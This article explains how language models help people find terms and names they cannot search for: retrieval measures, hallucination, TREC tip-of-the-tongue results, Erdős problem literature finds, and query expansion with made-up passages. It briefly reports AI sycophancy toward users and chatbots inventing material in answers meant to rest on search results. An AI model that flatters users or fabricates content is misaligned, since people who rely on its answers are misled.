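# Using language models as fuzzy search and as role-played experts: when their errors matter

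## Why newcomers cannot search a field, and what a language model adds

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people use them for something close to search. They describe a thing in whatever words they have and ask for its name. This is fuzzy search, whereas exact search matches the words a person typed against the words in a document. Some people also ask the chatbot to answer as a specialist would, such as a plumber or a patent lawyer. In either case the reply may be wrong, and the damage depends a good deal on what the person does with it.

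A homeowner might find white fuzz on a brick basement wall. Builders call it efflorescence. Water seeps through the brick, carries salts to the surface and evaporates, leaving the salts behind. There are guides, standards and laboratory papers on efflorescence, and the homeowner could learn from some of them. But they are hard to find by searching for "white fuzz on basement wall", which describes mold just as well.

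### Different words for the same thing

The homeowner's ignorance only partly explains this, because people who know a thing well also disagree about what to call it. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) collected the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favored the same term was below 0.20.

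If a fraction $p_i$ of people use word $i$ for an object, two people picked at random use the same word with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. Five equally popular words give $5 \times (1/5)^2 = 0.2$, so agreement below 0.20 means that people use more than five words for the object, and usually many more, because some words are more popular than others.

In earlier experiments by the same researchers, 48 secretarial and high-school students wrote instructions for correcting a marked-up text. Two students chose the same main verb for the same correction about 8 percent of the time. Even a single student who saw the same sort of correction twice repeated the verb only 34 percent of the time. When the researchers had people index recipes, cooking teachers writing for other experts agreed with one another less often than novices writing for novices (0.11 against 0.32). The groups were tiny, so the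 gap may not mean much, but the results show no sign that expertise leads people to choose the same word.

Furnas and colleagues simulated a common design for search systems, in which each object has one name, chosen by the designer. They found that users would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many ordinary situations. This is roughly how often any two people choose different words for the same object, and the designer and the user are two such people. Their remedy was unlimited aliasing, in which the system accepts every word anyone uses for an object. This improved success several-fold, but it requires someone to collect those words first.

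### A gap that the searcher cannot describe

Unlike the people in these experiments, who had the object in front of them, a newcomer to a field often has only a problem and does not know what kind of thing would solve it. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, called this an anomalous state of knowledge, in which the searcher recognizes that something is missing but generally cannot specify what would fill the gap.

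Belkin and colleagues argued that ordinary search rests on a "best-match" principle, which treats the query as a sketch of the ideal document and returns whatever resembles it most. But a query comes from what the searcher does not know, so there is little reason to expect it to look like a document, which sets out what its author knows. They preferred to let people describe their problem in an interview and to work out the need from there, over several rounds. They judged best-match search intuitively appropriate for the needs of only two of the 35 people in their design study. Because this was their judgment and not a measured failure rate, it is better evidence that the difficulty is common than of how much it harms searches.

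Information scientists make a related distinction between lookup and exploratory search. In a lookup, the searcher can say in advance what would count as an answer, such as the year of a treaty. In exploratory search, people want to learn about something or investigate it, so they try a query, read a little, pick up some vocabulary and try again. Athukorala et al. (2016) compared the two in a controlled study, using fact-finding, navigation and question answering as lookup tasks, and comparison, knowledge acquisition and planning as exploratory ones. The homeowner starts out exploring, but after learning the word "efflorescence" can do much of the remaining search by lookup.

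### How search engines match words, and how researchers score them

A sparse retriever scores documents by weighted terms. The classic example, BM25, uses only words that the query and the document share, and gives rare words more weight. A page headed "Efflorescence: soluble salts in masonry" shares no word with the query "white fuzz on basement wall", so if the rest of the page shares none either, BM25 gives it a score of zero. A dense retriever turns the query and every document into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers (vectors), and ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. It can therefore rank the page on salts highly even if the page and the query have no words in common.

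In *Information Retrieval*, Dumais compares two search methods on nine titles of technical memoranda, five on human-computer interaction and four on graph theory, a branch of mathematics. For the query "human computer interaction", word matching finds three of the five relevant titles. It misses "The EPS user interface management system" and one other because they refer to users and systems instead of humans and computers. The second method, latent semantic indexing, is a forerunner of today's dense retrievers. It compresses the table of word counts into a few dimensions, so that words which appear in similar contexts get similar coordinates. With this method, the same query retrieves all five relevant titles and none of the others. On larger collections, it did about 30 percent better than comparable word matching.

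The nine titles also serve to explain the usual measures.

- **Recall** is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Word matching found three of five, a recall of 0.6.
- **Precision** is the share of the documents found that are relevant. For a reader who wants human-computer interaction, the query "survey" brings up one relevant title and "Graph minors: A survey", so precision is 0.5.
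- **nDCG@10** scores how well a system ranks the first ten results, from 0 to 1 (papers often print it as 0 to 100). In its simplest form, each relevant document at rank $r$ adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$, and one divides the total by the best total possible. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.5 when it comes third, and 0 when it falls outside the top ten.

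Searchers can see when a search returns irrelevant results (poor precision), but not when it misses relevant ones (poor recall). Dumais reported that searches in controlled tests routinely missed 50 to 80 percent of the material that the experimenters knew to be relevant, and outside a test nobody has a list of what was missed. A newcomer who types the wrong word may get a respectable page of results and never learn that they missed the main literature.

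### What a language model adds

In pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, a program has the model predict the next word throughout a huge collection of text. It compares each prediction with the word that really follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word a little more probable. Books on masonry put "efflorescence" near "white", "powder", "salt" and "brick", so after training, a prompt with several of those words raises the probability of "efflorescence". A prompt with "fuzz" where the books have "deposit" can do the same, because its other words still appear near "efflorescence" in the books. In effect, the model holds a vast alias list of the kind Furnas and colleagues wanted, and nobody had to compile it object by object.

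A language model can also work from a half-formed description that would defeat a best-match system. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (2023), the mathematician Terence Tao described routinely asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, casual and vaguely phrased questions where he would once have needed a carefully prepared search query. He also noted that GPT-4's mathematics often turned out to be nonsense on close reading, but that even the nonsense often included relevant concepts. A mathematician could therefore take leads from text that was worthless as a proof.

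A second stage of training, fine-tuning, shapes the model to follow instructions, typically using human feedback. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that the model still predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. The guide also warns that fine-tuning induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. So the homeowner will probably get a better answer by describing the wall than by asking, "This is mold, isn't it?"

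### Why the same process produces false details

Language models can produce text that reads as plausible but is false or refers to something that does not exist. This is usually called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong.

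Their explanation begins with the kind of fact involved. Spelling follows patterns that recur all over the training text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not met the date in training has nothing to infer it from. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors for such arbitrary facts. With at least 99 percent probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta .$$

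Here $s$ is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once; $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for a birthday); $N$ is the number of training examples; and $\delta$ is the calibration error, how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies. When $E$ and $N$ are large and $\delta$ is small, the three corrections are small and the limit is close to $s$. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

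Facts that occur only once in a model's training data matter because their share estimates how much the data is missing. The reasoning goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's. If many items in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many others. When a birthday is missing, a calibrated model spreads its probability over the whole year, so almost any date it gives is wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in the data many times.

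Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They find that one-off details produce unavoidable errors at this stage of training, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not. This suggests roughly which parts of a chatbot's reply to doubt. Many texts link white deposits on brick to the word "efflorescence", but the clause number of a building standard, or the title of one paper on salt damage, may appear once or never. In a very small specialty, the name itself may be rare and therefore also more doubtful.

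Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed table of answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to decline more often, but they argue that the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. They examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a test deducts nine points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

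*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents Anthropic's research on the internal computations of its model Claude. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the researchers found a default circuit that makes Claude decline to answer, which other features switch off when a question concerns a familiar subject. If a name is familiar but Claude lacks the details, those features can switch the circuit off by mistake, and Claude invents an answer. A newcomer's follow-up questions tend to involve such names.

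### A term to look up, or an answer to believe

Early advice on chatbots was wary of such uses. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) called using them as search engines a pervasive mistake. He drew on the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a "blurry jpeg" of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding fine detail, so the image it stores is an approximation. ChatGPT's answers are also approximations, but their fluent sentences make this hard to see. Yet the same post recommended language models as the "world's most effective thesaurus" for people who need a word that hints at something, which is roughly fuzzy search.

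This advice is partly out of date, because most chatbots can now search the web. Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard could already do so when Willison wrote, copying the results into the model's prompt. Working from that text is better than relying on memory alone, but Willison caught both Bing and Bard adding invented material to passages that should have come entirely from the search results.

Suppose the homeowner describes the wall to a chatbot, which replies that the fuzz is probably efflorescence, that it is harmless, and that a coat of masonry sealer will stop it. The homeowner can then search for "efflorescence", either alone or added to the original query (query expansion). The word is a candidate to check against a source other than the model before relying on it. If it fits, the search turns up photographs and building guides that match the wall. If the chatbot had instead given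 the name of some fungus, or a word that does not exist, the pictures would look wrong or there would be none, and the homeowner would have lost a minute.

The homeowner can instead believe the reply and buy the sealer. Acting on a model's statement without checking it is called reliance. If water is still coming through the brick, the sealer can trap salts behind the surface, where they crystallize and push the face off the brick. Although the chatbot gave the right name, the homeowner discovers that its advice was wrong when the brick is damaged.

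## Finding the name of something from a description

The homeowner gave the chatbot a vague description, got a name back, and then had to decide whether it was the right one. Someone who has only forgotten a name can often recognize it on sight, as most people do with the title of a film they have seen. The homeowner had never seen the word "efflorescence" before, so the only way to decide was to look it up.

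The search can therefore fail because the model does not offer the right name or because the person passes it over. If the candidates include the right name with probability $c$, and the person then picks it with probability $r$, the search succeeds with probability $c \times r$. This is at most $c$, even if the person has perfect judgment ($r = 1$). The best measurements of $c$ come from searches for things that people have forgotten, because the experimenters know the right answer in those searches.

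### Half-remembered actors, films and clouds

NIST, the US standards institute, runs a yearly comparison of search systems called the Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC. In each part, or track, every group gets the same documents and queries and sends back ranked lists of documents, known as runs. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a track on things that people know but cannot name. The track had 622 queries and 6,407,814 Wikipedia articles, with one correct article for each query. The answers were of 53 kinds, including films, celebrities, cheeses and types of cloud. Nine groups, counting the organizers, submitted 32 runs.

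The queries came from three sources. For 150 of them, a program showed pictures to NIST's assessors until one recognized a person, landmark or film but could not recall the name. The assessor wrote a description, then saw the Wikipedia page and confirmed that it was the right one. Another 172 came from a website where people ask about films they half remember. Language models wrote the other 300 from summaries of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to play someone with a hazy memory of the subject.

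One assessor was thinking of an actor who had recently been in television commercials, maybe for casinos, and was one of two men on a talk show with several women. The assessor added, "it's not the talk show with whoopi goldberg i'm pretty sure". The answer was Jerry O'Connell. One of the machine-written queries is closer to what a newcomer to a field might ask. It describes high, wispy clouds that appeared days before a storm but never brought rain themselves. The answer was "Cirrostratus fibratus".

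### Why a false memory defeats word matching

A human reader uses the remark about Whoopi Goldberg to rule out a program, but BM25 raises the score of every page that contains "whoopi" or "goldberg", and raises it a lot because these words are rare.

False memories do similar damage. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a person who writes "I think the actor was Tom Hanks" about a film that starred Bill Paxton. BM25's weight for a word is roughly $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 6.4 million articles, a name that occurs in 640 has a weight of $\ln(10{,}000) \approx 9.2$, and an everyday word that occurs in 640,000 has a weight of $\ln(10) \approx 2.3$. One wrong name can count as much as four correct ordinary words.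 Films with Hanks move up the ranking and the right film gains nothing from the name, because BM25 does not treat "I think" as a sign of doubt.

In *Hedge Removal, Query Drift, and the Simulation Gap in Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval*, Sotic and Kamps tried to repair such queries with fixed rules. Deleting about 120 expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" and "I believe", raised nDCG@10 on the test queries only from 0.122 to 0.126, which could easily be chance. Subtracting points from pages that matched something the searcher had ruled out, such as a sequel or a remake, changed nothing. Even after the deletions, BM25's first 100 results included the right article for only 32 percent of the queries. Reordering those results could not have helped the other queries, and Sotic and Kamps attribute these misses to the vocabulary problem.

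### What the language models contributed

Several groups used language models to do better, in quite different ways. Arguello and colleagues report these results for five runs. Each query has one right answer, so recall@1000 is the share of queries whose answer appears in the first thousand results.

| Run | What the language model did | nDCG@10 | Recall@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Nothing | 0.122 | 0.49 |
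| Gemini | Named up to 20 articles | 0.295 | 0.35 |
| BM25 with gpt-oss | Cut words from the query | 0.308 | 0.76 |
| Gemini plus two search methods | Named articles, then reordered all results | 0.383 | 0.66 |
| Best run | Listed clues, named articles, reordered results | 0.658 | 0.91 |

The Gemini run is the closest to a person asking a chatbot for a name. In *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*, Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026) gave each query to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model of that year, and asked for up to 20 titles of Wikipedia pages, each with a relevance score from 1 to 5. A program then looked for each title in the collection, trying the exact title first, then redirects from other names, then the title without any part in parentheses. This lookup was a crude check. It removed most titles that Gemini had made up, because there was usually no article to match them, but it kept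 the titles of real but irrelevant films.

Gemini put the right article in the first ten for 215 of the 622 queries, against 108 for BM25. When the right name was in Gemini's first ten, it was usually at the top. The average score for those queries was 0.85 (the run's nDCG@10 divided by the share of queries it answered in the first ten), where first place is worth 1 and second place 0.63. Extending Gemini's list from ten names to twenty found the answer to only three more queries. BM25's list contained the right article for 302 queries, but mostly too far down for anyone to scroll to it.

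These figures depend heavily on the queries. Before the test, Zhou and colleagues tried the same method on two sets of questions from the film website, and Gemini named the right film for only 14 to 17 percent of them. On a third practice set, of machine-written queries, it reached 63 percent. Their strongest system combined Gemini's names with results from BM25 and a dense retriever, then had Gemini reorder everything. In the final test, it found the answer for 89 percent of the assessors' queries but only 59 percent of those from the film website. The assessors described things they had recognized from a picture, which favors famous things, and those appear often in the text that models learn from. People tend to bring a film to such a website after their own searches have failed.

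Some models may also have been trained on the test questions. The film website and its answers are public, and Arguello and colleagues note that it is getting harder for participants to guarantee that their models were not trained on the test data. Gemini scored poorly on the film questions, so it is unlikely to have memorized most of them.

The run named "BM25 with gpt-oss" has about the same nDCG@10 as Gemini's, but it used the model to shorten queries, not to recall names. In *Webis at TREC 2025*, Fröbe, Merker and colleagues report telling the model to remove words that were unlikely to help the search. According to *Runs*, NIST's catalog of the submissions, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shortened each query in response to five different prompts, BM25 searched with each of the five versions, and a formula merged the lists. Such formulas typically give a document $\sum_i 1/(60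 + r_i)$ points, where $r_i$ is its rank in list $i$. A page that comes fifth in all five lists then gets 0.077 points and ranks above a page that comes first in one list and is missing from the others, which gets 0.016.

With this method, BM25 found the right article for about 475 queries instead of 302. A wordy description of a memory contains many details that can only mislead a word-matching system, such as where the person was sitting or who else was in the room. But the model mattered too, because the same five prompts with a Llama model reached an nDCG@10 of only 0.197. Fröbe and colleagues do not report whether gpt-oss only deleted words, so it may sometimes have added helpful ones.

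The best run combined a search of Wikipedia with answers that language models recalled from training. In *SRCB at TREC 2025*, Li, Zhang and colleagues first had DeepSeek-V3 turn each query into a list of clues and told it not to guess the answer. A dense retriever used the clues to pick 2,000 articles, and a second program, trained on similar queries, ranked them. DeepSeek-R1 named up to ten Wikipedia articles from its training, and the group inserted these at places 11 to 20 in the list. DeepSeek-V3 then reordered the top 20. For films, the group inserted the names from sixth place onward, and GPT-5 made the final choice among the top four.

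Li and colleagues also submitted a run without DeepSeek-R1's names, which had an nDCG@10 of 0.616. Much the same system with the names in places 11 to 20 scored 0.645. The names helped because the right Wikipedia article often did not mention what the searcher remembered, so comparing the query with the article could not match that detail. A language model may have picked it up from a review or a fan page. Still, most of the best run's lead came from searching and sorting real articles. A person who asks a chatbot without web search has only the model's names to go on, though newer models should produce more correct names than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

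### Getting the vocabulary without the name

Asking for the name of a particular film or actor is unusually demanding. A newcomer to a field often needs only the terms specialists use, and can find the rest by searching. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues looked at whether a small model supplies such terms. They prompted Mistral 7B to rewrite the track's queries as short keyword searches using vocabulary from the relevant field, and gave examples such as "epistolary novel" for books and "biochemical pathway" for science. They also told the model not to guess at names or add facts.

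They then read 100 of the rewritten queries and found that the model had used specialist vocabulary in 63 and only general phrases, such as "a movie about", in the other 37. It mostly obeyed the ban on guessing. Of 94 indirect references, such as "the author of" some book, it replaced only one with an actual name and paraphrased 89. So a model can bring a query closer to a field's language without guessing the answer. But the count of 63 does not show how many of the specialist terms were the best ones for the search, or whether those 63 queries did better than the other 37, and the examples in the prompt may have encouraged the model to add such terms.

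The rewriting as a whole did help. On the full test, BM25's recall@1000 rose from 0.49 to 0.63. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 queries by type, and their percentages correspond to these numbers of queries with the right article in the first thousand results:

| Type of query | Queries | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual or descriptive memory | 54 | 20 | 28 |
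| Several conditions at once | 34 | 18 | 21 |
| False memory | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Simple request for a known thing | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The gain for false memories is large as a percentage but amounts to two queries. The loss on simple requests is one query, though it makes sense that a person who already has good search words gains little from a rewrite. The table's counts add up to 57 correct articles, but when the researchers ran the rewriter three times on 100 test queries chosen with the same random seed, it found the right article for 70 to 75 of them. The direction of the result is believable, though the exact counts may be unreliable.

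### A vague question about a theorem

Mathematicians have the same trouble with theorems, which often carry the name of a person and give no hint of their content. Cramér's theorem is an example. It concerns the average of many independent random quantities, such as the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses, and gives the rate at which a large departure from the expected value becomes unlikely:

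$$P(\text{average of } n \text{ trials} \geq x) \approx e^{-n I(x)}, \qquad I(x) = \max_t \left[\, t x - \ln E(e^{tX}) \,\right].$$

Here $X$ is the result of one trial, $E$ is the expected value, and $x$ is above the expected result. The approximation gives only the exponential part of the decay. For a fair coin and $x = 0.6$, $I(x)$ is about 0.02, so the chance of getting at least 60 percent heads shrinks by a factor of roughly 2.7 with every 50 additional tosses. A person could understand all of this and need the formula without knowing to search for "Cramér".

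In 2023, Terence Tao informally tested GPT with a vaguely worded question that could be answered by identifying Cramér's theorem. The Stack reported that the model mentioned some relevant concepts, but the details were nonsense. In September 2024, Tao repeated the question with o1, a new OpenAI model that worked through a problem before answering. It identified the theorem and gave a satisfactory answer.

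This was only one question, and o1's training text could have included the earlier attempt, because Tao had described it in public. Tao was not convinced by o1 overall, and compared working with it to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) describes him as having since moved from cautious experiments with AI to regular use, though a company article is not a neutral source.

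### Solutions that were already in print

Thomas Bloom runs a website, erdosproblems.com, that tracks the more than one thousand problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025, according to Scientific American, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site when he noticed that problem 339 seemed too straightforward to be open. When he had come across such problems before, he had searched Google until he found a reference to a solution. This time he asked ChatGPT, which led him to a solution published about twenty years earlier.

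Language models have since found other solutions. Google's Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that settled problem 1089, although the paper's author had not been aware of it. Such solutions are hard to find by exact search because the papers may never mention Erdős and may state the result in different terms. Checking them is much easier, because a mathematician can open the paper and see whether the theorem is there and answers the question.

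Later that October, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open when he does not know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers he did not know of. Weil deleted the post. The references were real and useful, and mathematicians could check them, but calling the problems "unsolved" wrongly implied that GPT-5 had discovered the solutions itself.

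### How many of the solutions are new

According to an early 2026 passage from Scientific American that Human Progress reprinted, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October. Most of this help was literature search. In many other cases, models had combined known theorems into new or improved solutions, often in a long exchange with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof of a previously unsolved problem with little human input.

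Models have produced many new proofs since then. The research group Epoch AI (2026) now uses Erdős problems as a benchmark and gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. As of 29 October 2026, every known solution to the benchmark's problems was more recent than the published training cutoff of every model tested. A model that solves one therefore cannot be reproducing a published solution from its training data, which is the usual worry with such problems.

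The most recent overall count comes from Willems (2026), who tracks changes to the database of Erdős problems. On 17 October 2026, the database listed 576 problems as resolved, 313 of them with a solution in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. The total includes decades of human work, so it doesn't show how many solutions came from AI. A Lean proof doesn't settle this either, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is the first.

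Sometimes it is hard to say whether a solution is new even when all the relevant papers are known. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that an OpenAI model solved problem 728 more or less on its own in January 2026. The mathematician Carl Pomerance then showed that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve it. Tao still credited the AI solution with being the first to address the problem explicitly, and added that this was partly because the original wording was poor and allowed trivial solutions. The model had not found an existing answer, but a specialist who thought of the right paper would have needed little more work to solve the problem.

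### Rogers' theorem, which the searches missed

Problem 281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980, is about removing integers according to their remainders. Removing all even numbers and all multiples of 4 leaves half of the integers, because every multiple of 4 is even. Removing the even numbers and the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 leaves only a quarter. The mathematician C. A. Rogers proved that, for any finite list of divisors, removing the multiples leaves at least as large a share of the integers as any other choice of remainders.

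The problem starts from an infinite list of divisors for which every choice of remainders leaves a share of zero. Erdős and Graham asked whether a long enough finite part of the list brings the share below any given positive level for every choice of remainders. In January 2026 Neel Somani put the question to an AI model and got a proof that it does, using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behavior of systems. A search found no earlier solutions, and for a short time the proof was thought to be the first.

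Then a user of the site's forum, KoishiChan, pointed out that Rogers' theorem makes the problem easy. The multiples are always the worst case, so it is enough to deal with them, and Harold Davenport and Erdős had already proved the necessary result about multiples in 1936. The AI proof was still correct, but the problem could have been solved with known results before Erdős and Graham posed it.

Tao looked into how everyone had missed the theorem. In a blog post of 19 January 2026, he wrote that it had appeared in print only on three pages of a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, who noted that Rogers had told them of it privately. He could find only three papers that cited it and no copy of the result online, which might explain why the AI tools did not find it. Wikipedia's *Rogers sieving theorem* likewise describes it as a folk theorem for many years, with little published documentation.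 Specialists had not done much better than the models. The five mathematicians who wrote a well-known 2007 paper on a related Erdős problem learned of the theorem only when a colleague told them about it, and Erdős himself appears not to have had it in mind in 1980.

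## Rewriting a query with text that may be false

A search program can use a language model to write extra text about a query, then search with that text and discard it. The user never sees the text, so they can't check it for mistakes. Chatbots that search the web by themselves also write their own queries. The search still returns only real documents, so a mistake in the extra text can change which documents the user gets but not their contents.

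Some researchers have argued that most mistakes in the added text do not change which documents a search returns, but others have found that adding the text makes searches much worse.

### Searching with a made-up passage

As Belkin and colleagues argued, there is little reason to expect a query to resemble the document that answers it. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, proposed having a language model write an imitation of that document and searching with the imitation. They called the method HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. It works as follows:

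1. The program sends the query to a language model with an instruction such as "Please write a passage to answer the question".
2. The model writes several passages, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
3. An encoder, the part of a dense retriever that turns text into vectors, produces a vector for each passage.
4. The program averages these vectors and returns the real documents whose vectors are closest to the average.

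For the query "white fuzz on basement wall", the model might write that white deposits on basement walls are usually efflorescence, caused by salts in the brick, and that a 1987 survey found it in 40 percent of brick houses. The survey may never have happened, but the passage reads like a building guide, so its vector should lie near those of real guides to efflorescence.

If the model writes $N$ passages $\hat d_1, \dots, \hat d_N$ for a query $q$, and $f$ is the encoder, the vector for the search is

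$$\hat v_q = \frac{1}{N+1}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\hat d_k) + f(q)\right].$$

The query counts as one more passage in this average. The program then scores each real document $d$ by the inner product of $\hat v_q$ and $f(d)$, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

Gao and colleagues expected the passages to contain factual errors. They argued that the encoder has to drop details to compress a whole passage into one vector, so it would keep the topic and filter out errors such as the invented survey.

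Averaging may also reduce errors. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026), a paper on medical search, describes HyDE as relying on this dilution. Suppose each passage's vector is $c + e_k$, where $c$ is what all the passages share and $e_k$ is what is specific to passage $k$. If the $e_k$ are independent and point in random directions, the typical length of their average over $N$ passages shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so eight passages reduce it by a factor of about 2.8. The DeepSeek model that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai made errors of this sort. But if a model gives the same wrong name every time, the name is part of $c$, and averaging doesn't remove it.

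Gao and colleagues tested HyDE on DL19, a set of 43 web-search questions from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, with a collection of 8.8 million passages. They used Contriever, an encoder trained to place similar texts close together but never trained on questions paired with their answers. With the original queries, Contriever had an nDCG@10 of 44.5 out of 100, and BM25 had 50.6. HyDE with the same encoder raised recall@1000 from 74.6 to 88.0 percent and reached an nDCG@10 of 61.3, close to the 62.1 of a version of Contriever trained on a large set of questions and answers.

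This shows that made-up passages can improve a search a lot, but Gao and colleagues did not compare accurate passages with inaccurate ones, so we can't conclude that false details are harmless. When they replaced OpenAI's model with a smaller one from Cohere, the score fell to 53.8, and with Google's still smaller Flan-T5 it fell to 48.9. Smaller models tend to make more factual errors, but they may also write less relevant passages, so these scores don't show whether the errors made the search worse.

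### An invented shop category

The same method can pick an item from a fixed list. An online furniture shop may want to file the query "brown coffee table" under one of its hundreds of product categories. Sending the whole list to a language model with every query is expensive. It is cheaper to show a small model a few sample categories and ask it to make up a new one that fits the query.

In one example from 2026, the model invented the category "Furniture / Living Room / Tables / Coffee", which the shop didn't have. The program turned the name into a vector and looked for the real category with the nearest vector.

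Counting words gives a rough idea of the calculation. The invented name has five different words, each used once. The real category for coffee tables uses "tables" three times, "furniture" and "coffee" twice each, and "living", "room" and "end" once each. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\frac{2 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 2}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{20}} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9.$$

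The same calculation for other categories gives lower values.

| Real category | Closeness to the invented one |
|---|---|
| Furniture / Living Room Furniture / Coffee Tables & End Tables / Coffee Tables | 0.90 |
| Furniture / Living Room Furniture / Coffee Tables & End Tables / End & Side Tables | 0.78 |
| Furniture / Office Furniture / Desks | 0.37 |
| Décor & Pillows / Decorative Pillows & Blankets / Throw Pillows | 0 |

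A real encoder does better than this because it also places different words with related meanings close together. In the example, it picked the coffee tables as well.

The customer never sees the invented category, because the program can return only categories from the list. But the category it returns may still be wrong. The program always returns the nearest one, so a customer who searches for a kayak, which the shop does not sell, might get garden furniture.

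### Keeping the original query

*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) also has a model write a passage that answers the query, but adds the passage to the original query. For BM25, it repeats the query five times and puts the passage after it. Without the repetition, the passage's words would mostly determine the score, since a passage is much longer than a typical query.

With Query2doc, BM25 can find the page on soluble salts that it missed with the query "white fuzz on basement wall", if the model's passage mentions efflorescence or salts.

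On DL19, Query2doc raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 51.2 to 66.2 by searching with the query and the passage together. The passage alone scored only 48.7. The combination presumably did better because the passage supplied vocabulary that the query lacked, while the query kept the search on its subject.

Wang and colleagues give an example of a false detail that did little damage. For the query "who sings monk theme song", about the television series *Monk*, the model correctly gave the song's title, "It's a Jungle Out There", and its singer, Randy Newman. It also wrote that the series had used the song since its premiere in 2002, but the song arrived with the second season in 2003. The passage that answered the query contained the title and the singer's name, so it received many points for matching these correct details. The wrong year could add only a few points to pages that mentioned 2002.

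Better models produced better expansions. The smallest model Wang and colleagues tried, with 1.3 billion parameters, raised BM25's score only to 52.0, while GPT-4 raised it to 69.2. They observed that smaller models wrote shorter passages with more factual errors. Because length and accuracy varied together, it is hard to tell, as with HyDE, how much of the difference came from the errors.

### Does the model have to know the answer?

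In *Monk*'s case, the model gave the right answer but got a side detail wrong. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was typical of the successes. If a model was trained on Wikipedia and the test is to find Wikipedia passages, its "hypothetical" document may largely repeat the real one.

They tested HyDE and Query2doc on three sets of fact-checking claims, where annotators had recorded the evidence for or against each claim. Seven language models wrote the passages. For each claim, a program checked whether the recorded evidence entailed any sentence in the passage, meaning that the sentence must be true if the evidence is. They called a claim matched if its passage had at least one such sentence. Between 28 and 84 percent of claims were matched, depending on the model, the method and the set of claims.

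Both methods improved the search overall, but on average they helped only with matched claims. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, BM25 alone found 31.0 percent of the evidence in its first five results. Query2doc with passages from GPT-4o-mini found 36.4 percent overall, with 40.5 percent for matched claims and 23.8 percent for unmatched ones.

Comparing 23.8 with 31.0 does not show whether the passages made the search worse for unmatched claims, because 31.0 covers all the claims. Yoon and colleagues do not report how BM25 alone did on the unmatched ones, which may be harder to begin with, for instance because they concern obscure subjects.

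A short calculation shows how much this matters. About 75.8 percent of the claims were matched. Suppose that the passages made no difference at all to the unmatched claims, so that BM25 alone also found 23.8 percent of their evidence. It would then have to find 33.3 percent for the matched claims, because

$$0.758 \times 33.3 + 0.242 \times 23.8 \approx 31.0.$$

This is entirely plausible, so the results are compatible both with passages that helped matched claims without affecting the others and with passages that did real harm.

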